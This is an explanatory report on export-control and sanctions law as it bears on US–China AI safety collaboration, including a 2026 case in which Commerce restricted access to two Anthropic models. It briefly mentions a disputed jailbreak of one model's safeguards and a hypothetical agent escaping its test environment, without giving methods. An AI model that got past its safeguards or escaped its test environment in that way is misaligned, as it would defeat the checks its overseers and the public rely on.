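# Legal exemptions for scientific contact with researchers in rival states, and whether they could protect AI safety exchange

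## What has to be legal before two scientists in rival states can work together

Governments that restrict trade, payments and travel with a rival state usually still allow some scientific contact, through exemptions in export-control law, permissions under economic sanctions, visas for scholars and, occasionally, agreements with the rival government itself. Most of the written instruments are American. Several date from the Cold War, when US officials chose to let basic research circulate while keeping weapons-related technology from the Soviet Union, and universities have relied on them ever since. Today they matter most for contact with China. AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is one field that depends on them.

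American and Chinese scientists already collaborate often on AI safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that researchers in the two countries collaborate with each other more than those of any other pair, and that in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the most frequent partner of American authors on AI safety papers. Most American papers on the subject still have no foreign co-author. This collaboration grew under rules for a period when relations were tense but not openly hostile. Officials might cancel the permissions if there were a military clash or a near-total embargo.

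Suppose a researcher at a US university has a colleague at a Chinese institute on the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign organisations to which exports need a license. The two want to share (a) a paper one of them has published, (b) an unpublished method for testing AI models, (c) access to a model that its developer has not released to the public, and (d) a warning about a dangerous incident.

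In February 2026, two congressional committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who had also held a post at HPSTAR, a Chinese high-pressure science centre on the Entity List. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the chairmen counted about 58 papers co-authored by the professor that acknowledged Energy Department support, 31 of them with HPSTAR. They alleged a breach involving a different Chinese institution, under a law that bars NASA from spending federal money on cooperation with China. Co-authorship with a listed institute is not in itself an export offence.

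### Seven acts and their regulators

Working together involves several separate acts, which different laws govern. Two US agencies come up repeatedly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, administers economic sanctions.

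| Act | Main US law | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | First Amendment; EAR provisions on published information; the exemption for informational materials in sanctions law | Courts, BIS, OFAC |
| Reviewing and editing a colleague's manuscript | Sanctions law, since editing can count as a service; EAR for the contents | OFAC, BIS |
| Sharing unpublished technology | EAR; separate arms regulations for military technology | BIS, State Department |
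| Giving access to software or models | EAR | BIS |
| Travelling | Immigration law; a few sanctions programmes | State Department, Homeland Security, OFAC |
| Paying or being paid | Sanctions law; conditions on research grants | OFAC, funding agencies |
| Talking to officials | The Logan Act of 1799, against unauthorised dealings with foreign governments over their disputes with the United States | Justice Department |

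No single office can grant every permission a joint project needs. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states that an exporter may have to satisfy several agencies at once, and that complying with US rules does not remove obligations under foreign law. The Chinese colleague therefore needs Beijing's permission as well. One refusal can limit a project even when the other permissions are in place. Two scientists may be free to publish together and still never meet because a consular officer has refused one of them a visa.

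### Export controls and the Entity List

An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR." If it is not, the regulations impose no obligation. If it is, the exporter needs a license only if another provision requires one because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or how they will use it. BIS lists sensitive items on the Commerce Control List. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on that list are classified as EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a license.

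Sharing technology can count as an export even when nothing is shipped. BIS treats technology as "released" when a foreign person learns it by inspecting an item or through a spoken or written exchange, so a technical phone call to Shanghai can be an export. A conversation in a Boston laboratory can be one too, because BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export". Boston College's *Key Definitions*, guidance for its staff, gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. The export counts as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a scientist born in China who has since become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

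The Entity List changes the second step. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes listed parties as those the government suspects of illegal activity or of threatening national security. For most of them, the license requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items that a neighbouring, unlisted university could receive without a license. The first step is unchanged, so information outside the EAR can still lawfully go to a listed institute, and HPSTAR's listing alone did not make the Stanford professor's co-authorships export violations.

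The EAR also restrict certain activities of US persons, wherever they are, that relate to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or some military-intelligence users. A researcher whose colleague's institute does weapons work has to consider that rule even if the two exchange no controlled technology.

### Sanctions and the SDN List

Under US sanctions, Americans may not do business with people and organisations on OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN List) and must freeze their assets. Paying a conference fee to an institute on the Entity List is not an export of technology, but paying the same fee to an SDN is a violation unless OFAC has permitted it. Providing unpaid services to an SDN can also be a violation.

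OFAC's restrictions also apply to any organisation at least half owned by SDNs, whereas the Entity List has historically covered only the named party. In September 2025 BIS adopted an Affiliates Rule to close that gap. *BIS's 50% Rule* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the rule adds listed parties' stakes together, so a company owned 30% by one and 20% by another would be restricted. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027.

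The institute in the example is only on the Entity List. OFAC could add it to the SDN List overnight if it met the criteria of a sanctions programme, and the two scientists would lose most of what they could do together, even though the exemptions had not been repealed. A listed party can petition for removal, but the restrictions apply while it waits.

### Exemption, general license, specific license

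An exemption takes an activity outside a restriction altogether. Nobody applies for it, and no office has to agree.

A general license lets anyone who meets its published terms do something that sanctions would otherwise forbid. Treasury has issued some for academic exchange. Under the procedural rules of OFAC, Treasury's sanctions office, some users of general licenses must file reports, and a late report may nullify the permission and turn a lawful transaction into an apparent violation.

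A specific license covers one named applicant and one described activity. The applicant must disclose everyone with an interest in the transaction. OFAC's policy is to refuse a specific license where a general one already applies. A rejected applicant may ask OFAC to reconsider based on new facts.

The forms also differ in what happens when the government withdraws them. If OFAC cancels a general license, the underlying prohibition applies immediately. If BIS deletes an exemption from the EAR, the information becomes subject to the EAR, but sharing it requires a license only if another provision calls for one. An American who shares unremarkable technology with an unlisted Chinese university might notice no change, while one who shares it with a colleague at an Entity List institute would need a license that same day.

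### The four things to share

Published information that anyone can obtain without restriction, in a library, a journal or on an open website, is not subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats unpublished manuscripts the same way, so authors may send them to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers as long as they intend to make the work public if a journal accepts it.

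The researcher has to ask whether the unpublished test method is "technology" under the EAR, roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. The EAR do not cover information outside that definition. A method for testing models before release plausibly falls inside it, since the EAR count the testing of prototypes as part of development. If the two scientists intend to publish the method, the exclusion for fundamental research probably covers it. If they decide to withhold it, it becomes subject to the EAR, and the researcher needs a license to share it because the colleague is listed. There are good scientific reasons to withhold a test, because once it is on the internet developers can train models on it, deliberately or not, and the scores become much less informative. The subject of the test also matters to officials. Bucknall and colleagues warn that evaluations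 of what a model knows about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involve sensitive security information, and they think joint work on verification methods and shared protocols may carry less risk.

Giving the colleague the unreleased model's software would be an export, but letting him query the model on an American server has long been treated differently. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarises BIS's historical position: a foreigner's remote use of hosted software is not an export if he cannot download it and receives no code, license key or controlled technology. A rule of November 2026 narrows that position for large-scale computing power. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule targets the use of overseas data centres by companies from China and other restricted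 countries to train advanced models. One scientist's queries are very different from that, but they rest on the same line of agency opinions.

Warnings may be the most awkward kind of exchange to exempt. "An agent escaped its test environment last week" describes an event, and it is hard to read as technology. But a useful warning also explains how the agent got out and which safeguard failed, and that detail can amount to information for developing or running a system. The researcher could put everything on a public website, which would take it outside the US Export Administration Regulations but would also give the method to anyone who wanted to copy it. The exemptions favour openness, while a careful person would send the most serious warnings privately. Washington and Beijing have agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times'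 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but that channel links governments rather than researchers.

### How hard each permission is to withdraw

The forms of permission, from the most durable to the least, are constitutional right, statute, published regulation, general license and agency letter.

Removing a constitutional right takes either an amendment, approved by two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, or a Supreme Court willing to read the text more narrowly. Neither happens in the weeks of a crisis, so the First Amendment is the strongest legal protection for published papers. But courts enforce it afterwards, and only when someone raises it in a case. A university lawyer who has to decide by Friday whether a professor may send a file will get little help from a judgment three years away.

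Only a new statute can change an existing one, and passing it takes majorities in Congress and the President's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. The main statutory exemption bars the President from using his emergency sanctions powers against books, papers and similar materials, and he cannot suspend it by declaring an emergency. But Congress can act quickly when it wants to, and the annual defense bill is a convenient way to pass new restrictions. The fiscal 2026 bill included the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federally funded researchers' use of equipment and services from designated biotechnology companies.

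Published regulations are less secure in export control than in most fields. Federal agencies ordinarily must propose a change, take comments and wait before it takes effect, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from these requirements. BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, suspended it that November, and a year later extended the suspension by two months without considering the comments it had received (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). National Law Review points out that the new date matches the end of the US–China trade truce. If the truce fails, BIS can bring the rule back. The exclusion for fundamental research, on which the unpublished test method depends, is also a BIS regulation, so BIS could change it in the same way.

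OFAC can amend or revoke a general license "at any time", and the same clause in the eCFR covers its regulations. Its rulemaking is also generally exempt from notice and comment, so there is little legal difference between a published regulation and a general license. The practical difference is that OFAC may issue a general license by posting it on its website and can revoke it the same way.

Agency letters offer the weakest protection. BIS wrote in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Companies relied on that opinion for years, until the remote-access rule of November 2026 narrowed it, effective on publication. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed new statutory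 power, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule. If BIS did exceed its statutory authority, a court may eventually rule so, but the rule applies in the meantime.

Letters can also impose restrictions. In an "is informed" letter, BIS tells one company that a license requirement applies to it, without publishing a rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the November rule includes this power for items at risk of reaching the data centres the rule restricts. Under a parallel provision for foreign-made goods, a senior BIS official may give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. If BIS sent such a notice to the developer of the unreleased model, the two scientists might learn of it only when the colleague's account stopped working.

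## The exclusion for fundamental research in US export controls

US export controls do not apply to the results of basic and applied research that scientists are free to publish. This rule, which universities call the fundamental-research exclusion, can cover draft code, laboratory meetings and phone calls to a co-author in Shanghai as well as finished papers. Foreign students in the United States depend on it, because without it many ordinary conversations in an American laboratory could count as deemed exports.

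### Soviet access and the Corson report

By the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from American science, and some wanted tighter limits on what researchers could share openly. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* traces the dispute to a 1976 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of the problem. Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University, chaired the study.

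*Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) found that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, much of it useful to the military. Moscow had given intelligence assignments to some of the people it sent on official exchanges. But universities and open publication accounted for very little of the loss, and the National Academies panel behind the report seriously doubted that the Soviets could draw large military benefits from published science in the near term. Part of the evidence was secret intelligence, discussed only in a classified version, so outside readers could not check all of it. The panel worried more about know-how, the practical skill that a visitor picks up over a long stay on an American project.

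It recommended leaving university research alone unless the technology met all of these conditions:

- it was developing rapidly, and little time separated basic science from application;
- it had identifiable direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
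- the United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel said the government should consider classifying work that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. For the few projects that met every condition but did not justify classification, it proposed written agreements with mild restrictions. These would let the government bar citizens of named countries from the project and take 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, though the university would keep the right to publish. The panel advised against applying the EAR or the arms regulations to such projects when the government funded them. It preferred "security by accomplishment", or staying ahead through better research, to security through secrecy.

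President Reagan adopted much of this on 21 September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, a written instruction to federal agencies. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It excludes proprietary research and industrial development. Agencies are to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded work, the agency must classify it, and it must consider whether to do so before awarding the grant.

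The directive has nothing like the panel's mild written agreements. It leaves unclassified research open, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called this phrase a loophole. In its cover memorandum to Cabinet officers, the administration stressed that agencies could still control unclassified information wherever a statute expressly gave them the power. Export-control law is an obvious candidate. NSDD-189 therefore gives a scientist little protection by itself, and in practice protection depends on the text of the EAR.

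### The test in the regulations

In the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), section 734.7 of the EAR deals with published information and section 734.8 with fundamental research.

Publication includes journals, libraries, open websites and open conferences. The allowance for manuscripts that an author intends to make public covers sharing them with co-authors, editors, reviewers, organisers of open conferences and researchers doing fundamental research. Two kinds of published material remain controlled: some encryption software, and computer files ready to run on a machine that makes certain firearms.

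Unpublished results are outside the EAR if they come from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. The EAR's definition of fundamental research is similar to the one in NSDD-189 but broader. It adds mathematics and does not require federal funding or a university, so a company's scientists can qualify.

Under the regulations, researchers count as intending to publish to the extent that they are free to do so without restriction. A university lawyer can therefore judge intent by reading the grant and the contracts. If a contract lets the sponsor veto a paper, the results fail the test, even if the scientists are eager to publish. Research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

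The exclusion allows some review before publication. A sponsor may check a draft for confidential information it gave the researchers, if that is the review's only purpose. The researchers may accept a temporary delay to protect patent rights. Federal agencies and government-funded research centres may run clearance systems for their own scientists. If a sponsor has a broader right, such as a right to reject unwelcome findings, the exclusion does not cover the results until that right ends.

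Conditions in a government grant can also delay the exclusion. If a grant lets the agency withhold permission to publish, or keeps foreigners off the team, the exclusion applies only after the researchers have satisfied those conditions and are free to publish. A general reminder in the grant that export laws exist does not have this effect. The current text is stricter than what Corson's panel proposed. The panel suggested keeping certain nationalities off a project so that the work could stay unclassified without export controls, but a university that accepts such a term today may bring its unpublished results under those controls.

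### What the exclusion leaves out

The exclusion covers the results of research, but controlled technology used in the research stays controlled. The University of Hawaii tells its staff that foreign members of a team may see output data, while input data from a sponsor may be limited to US persons. If a chip company lends a university group a confidential design, for example, the group can discuss its findings with a Chinese doctoral student but may need a license before it shows the student the design.

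Physical items are also outside the exclusion, even when the recipient could read published papers about them. In August 2026 BIS announced a settlement with Plexon, a Texas company that makes equipment for recording brain activity. According to Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology*, Plexon had sent eight recording systems, worth about $180,000, to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, which was on the Entity List. Plexon agreed to a $1.7 million penalty, which BIS suspended for five years on conditions.

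Work under secrecy terms loses the exclusion as well. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its scientists that the exclusion applies only if they have accepted no limits on publication or on team members' citizenship. These conditions affect AI safety more than most academic fields because companies do much of the work. When a company vets its employees' papers to protect commercial secrets, the employees are not free to publish, so their unpublished technology is probably subject to the EAR until the company clears it.

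University guidance can be stricter than the law. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, written for research administrators, states that the exclusion does not cover research done abroad or collaboration with listed parties. Section 734.8 contains neither limit, and the Entity List does not restrict information outside the EAR. An official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) stated that, for scientists planning to publish, it made no difference where they worked or did the research. The university's caution makes sense for sanctioned parties and military technology, which have their own rules. But a professor who relied on that guidance alone might refuse lawful contact with a colleague at an Entity List institute.

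### Military technology and the rules of other countries

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control military technology, have a narrower exclusion. The current text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, limits it to accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so a company laboratory cannot use it. According to Oklahoma State University, a university project is disqualified if it accepts restrictions on publication or takes federal money that comes with specific controls on access to the results. The ITAR also define publication more narrowly. Releasing information to the public at large counts as publication only if the responsible US agency has approved it first, and presenting it at a conference counts only if the conference is in the United States.

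Other governments mostly follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which more than forty states, including Russia but not China, coordinate their export-control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2021) exempts technology "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research". Global Affairs Canada repeats that wording in its national guide, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2199* (2019) has the same exemption. In these lists, basic scientific research means work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles rather than to achieve a practical aim. The American exclusions also cover applied research.

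| | EAR | ITAR | Wassenaar and EU lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Basic and applied | Basic and applied | Basic only |
| Who can use it | Any institution, including companies | Accredited US universities and colleges | No limit by institution |
| Putting results online | Counts as publication | Counts after US agency approval | Counts if anyone may pass them on |

A German co-author can therefore need a license to send something that an American co-author may send freely, if the work is applied and the technology is on the control list. Most AI safety research has a practical aim, so the research exemption would help Europeans less than Americans. Europeans could still publish the work first and rely on the public domain exemption.

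### The published paper and the unpublished test method

In the example of the US researcher and her colleague at an Entity List institute, the published paper is outside the EAR, so she may send the file, translate it or explain it over the phone. If she describes unpublished improvements, she needs to rely on the exclusion for fundamental research instead.

Suppose she developed the unpublished method for testing AI models on a university grant with no secrecy terms and plans to write it up. She can send a draft to the colleague as a co-author, because the draft then counts as published information. She can also discuss the method before any draft exists, because it counts as fundamental research. Small practical details are probably covered even if they are left out of the final paper, because she is free to publish them.

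If a developer gives her confidential information about an unreleased model so that she can try the method on it, she may need a license to pass that information on, even if the method itself is excluded. The developer may ask to check her draft for its own secrets. But if the contract also lets the developer block a paper because the findings are dangerous, she is no longer free to publish, and the results fall outside the exclusion until the developer agrees to publication.

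Safety researchers often agree to wait before they publish a flaw so that the developer can fix it first. The EAR expressly allow a temporary delay for patents but have no matching provision for safety. A researcher who chooses to wait a month is probably still free to publish. If she has promised a sponsor to wait, she has accepted a restriction, and a cautious lawyer would treat the method as controlled until the month is over. If she voluntarily submits the work for US government review, the exclusion applies once she releases it in line with the review, which suggests she should not share it abroad while officials are still reading it.

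She may also publish the method but keep the test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. The description of the method stays excluded from the controls, but she may need a license to send the questions. For someone trying to keep a test useful, this is the most serious gap in the exclusion.

### Who could change it

The exclusion rests on a presidential directive and agency regulations, not a statute. A president could replace NSDD-189 by signing another directive, but duties under the EAR would not change until BIS amended section 734.8, which it could do as quickly as it issued the remote-access rule.

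Repealing the exclusion outright would be expensive, since universities would have to check what every foreign student and employee learns in the laboratory against the control list. A narrow exception is more likely and has a precedent. In 2020 BIS made an exception for firearms files, which stay controlled even after someone posts them online, and left the rest of section 734.7 unchanged. It could do the same for a particular kind of AI research, or for unpublished results that go to listed institutes. By contrast, when BIS put controls on the weights of the most advanced AI models in January 2025, it exempted published weights, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains. It has since rescinded those controls.

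The First Amendment protects the unpublished method less than the published paper. A license requirement for the method looks more like ordinary export control, and courts would probably defer more to the government.

Officials can also restrict AI exchange without changing the exclusion, which has never covered closed commercial models. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to two new models after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them, according to Masnick (2026), a writer at the technology site Techdirt.

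### The "quiet shift"

Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (March 2026) argues that the government is narrowing the exclusion in practice while continuing to endorse it. It starts with a memorandum that President Trump issued in January 2021 to protect federally funded research from foreign exploitation. The Biden administration accepted the memorandum's premise and told agencies to require security programmes at universities. Since then, according to the firm, NSF has restricted awards to people in certain foreign talent programmes, the Education Department has opened a new portal for reporting foreign gifts and contracts, and the Pentagon has tightened security for the fundamental research it funds.

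The lawyers also point to proposals in Congress. One bill would bar federal grants for fundamental research with Chinese universities that support national defense. A failed amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense bill would have gone further by requiring universities doing Pentagon-funded research related to dual-use items to track researchers after they left and report any later work with designated foreign entities to the Commerce Department.

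Nearly all of this evidence concerns money, disclosure and the choice of partners. None of these measures amends section 734.8, and the lawyers say only that tighter export controls could follow. Their claim is strongest on funding, where later events support it. Congress had already barred the Pentagon from giving universities grants for fundamental research with institutions on one of its lists. According to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026), that ban has been extended to this year's funds. In July 2026 NSF announced a similar ban covering several government lists, according to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026).

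The ban passed by Congress fits the exception for statutes in NSDD-189. The NSF ban, which the agency announced in a letter to grantees, fits it less obviously. Either way, the US researcher could meet every condition in the EAR and still lose her grant because of where her colleague works.

### The case for narrowing it

Supporters of tighter rules think the 1985 policy suits China less well than it suited the Soviet Union. During a dispute over controls on emerging technologies, Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security told Axios (*Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research*, 2018) that China uses legal as well as illegal methods to acquire technology and often exploits gaps in US law. House committee reports have since argued that joint institutes and university partnerships pass American know-how to the Chinese military. Corson's panel doubted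 that the Soviet Union could quickly turn American research into weapons. China has a much stronger technology industry, so this part of the panel's reasoning applies poorly there.

Universities replied in 2018 that controls would do more harm than good. Steve Eisner, who directed export compliance at Stanford, warned that top foreign students might stay away from universities that took on controlled work. Corson's panel had questioned whether controls were feasible, because universities lack the means to monitor the movement of people and information, and a determined rival has other channels, some outside US jurisdiction.

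The panel's four conditions still make a reasonable test for AI. Two are easier to meet, because the field moves quickly from research to application and many of its methods have both civilian and military uses. The condition that only the United States and its friends possess the technology is much harder to meet, because Chinese laboratories build advanced models and publish their own research. Most safety research would also give a foreign army little near-term benefit, though there are exceptions, such as a test that reveals which biological weapons questions a model can answer, or a technique that makes a model more dependable in combat. Under the panel's approach, officials could restrict AI safety research only in the rare cases that met all four conditions.

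Concern about AI itself provides another case for narrowing the exclusion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would prohibit some research because it could make AI more capable even without more computing power. It would also ban research into more efficient AI chips. Its supporting discussion cites the deemed-export rule and the ITAR as precedents for limiting what researchers may share, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as evidence that scientists may accept such limits voluntarily. The treaty is meant to stop dangerous research everywhere, whereas BIS controls are meant to keep technology from particular countries. But either approach would require a legal line between research that makes AI safer and research that makes it more powerful, and some work does both. For example, a method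 for making a model follow instructions more reliably reduces accidents and also makes the model more useful. A university lawyer who could not tell which side of the line the method fell on would probably advise against sending it abroad.

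## Export controls on frontier AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it needed a license before any foreigner could use its two most advanced models. By the end of the evening no customer anywhere, including Americans, could use them. Until then nobody had needed an export license to use a commercial AI model over the internet. In much safety testing, the tester sends questions over the internet to a model that stays on its developer's computers, so the order is good evidence of how fast officials can stop such testing.

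### Eighteen days in June

The models were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic offered it only to approved organisations. Fable is a public version with safeguards meant to block such work. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company tested Fable with the government before its release on 9 June and got approval (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). Then someone found a "jailbreak", a way past the safeguards, and Amazon reportedly took the matter to officials.

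The seriousness of the flaw remains in dispute. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described a jailbreak that could produce a working cyber weapon and said the company had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic described a narrow flaw that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

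Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required a license for sending either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so Anthropic needed a license even to give access to engineers on work visas in its own offices. Rozenshtein points out that such a ban could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

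On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of partners, including their foreign employees. The list held more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He kept the restrictions on Fable.

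The US lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

### The legal grounds

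Lutnick cited two provisions, according to the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which draws on the published letter. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before.

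The worry about foreign intelligence services had some basis. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used its coding agent in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The problem is the order's breadth, since Section 744.22 concerns named countries and Lutnick also applied it to Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce normally uses such letters to stop a company from supplying particular customers, such as Chinese chip buyers, and often follows them with a public rule.

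The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licenses. No interagency review preceded the letter to Anthropic. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that none was necessary. He said the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risk, and cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that assesses advanced models.

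Kessler's answer concerned "is informed" letters. In June, four members of Congress, two from each party, had raised a separate problem in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for identifying an emerging technology. If that process applied, Commerce appears to have skipped it. The members also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order rescinded, since Commerce had published no criteria.

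### Whether a prompt and its answer are an export

A person who uses Fable types a prompt and receives text, while the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and according to the Harvard Law Review, a model's answer releases neither. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

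Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Distillation does transfer ability, unlike a glance at a machine. But it takes a huge number of queries, and Harvard Law Review questions why the mere possibility of distillation should count when the possibility of reverse-engineering object code does not.

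Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory that fits the regulations better. Some answers could be controlled technology because they contain information needed to develop or use an item that the EAR already cover, such as software for cyberattacks. This would cover working exploit code but not a translation or a summary of a paper. It would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, and the company and the government disagreed about whether they could. Lutnick's letter did not rest on this theory, since he named the models but identified no controlled item that their answers would help anyone develop.

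In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote use. BIS also backed the bill. The vote gives the critics some support, since it suggests that House members thought BIS lacked the power. The November rule, which BIS issued without the Act, covers computing hardware. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), it requires licenses for advanced chips bound for some very large data centres.

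Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). The lawsuit might have settled the matter, but Commerce lifted the order a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide. The critics have the better reading of the regulations, but that did not help anyone using the models in June. Anthropic thought the order disproportionate but obeyed it within hours because Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties.

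### Evaluators abroad

Safety researchers outside the United States lost access. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that about 50 organisations, including security firms and researchers, belonged to the programme through which Anthropic offered Mythos. Anthropic suspended the programme along with everything else.

Lutnick's order made no exception for research, testing or allied governments, so it covered the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. After two weeks, Lutnick readmitted only American institutions, and foreign governments and companies still did not know when they would get access. Foreign testers were without access for at least eighteen days.

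The next interruption did not require export law. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute, although American testers had received it. This was a first for an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and the company gave no reason.

Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI released new models, and the White House reportedly asked them to withhold the models from the British until US authorities had finished testing them. Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a US official who called this the policy for every new frontier model. That policy is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late August, unless the Americans had already finished testing it. By 11 October the White House had reversed the decision,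 according to press reports cited by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

A developer can appeal a formal license requirement or sue, but an informal request gives it nothing to challenge. This request delayed testers from one of America's closest allies, so a Chinese institute would have to expect worse treatment.

### Model weights and the diffusion rule

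Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. Rozenshtein considers weights the easiest part of a model to control under export law, because they are the technology itself.

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control exports of frontier AI models through its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, eighteen close allies received preferential access, countries under a US arms embargo faced a near-total ban, and the rest had caps on the computing power they could import.

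Under the exemption for published weights, a company could have posted its weights online for every laboratory in China without permission, but would have needed permission to lend them to one careful laboratory in Beijing for safety work.

Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and did not enforce it. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, alongside the rule on remote access to chips, as WilmerHale notes. Closed weights now presumably count as EAR99. An institute on the Entity List would still need a license to receive them, and BIS could impose a wider requirement by letter.

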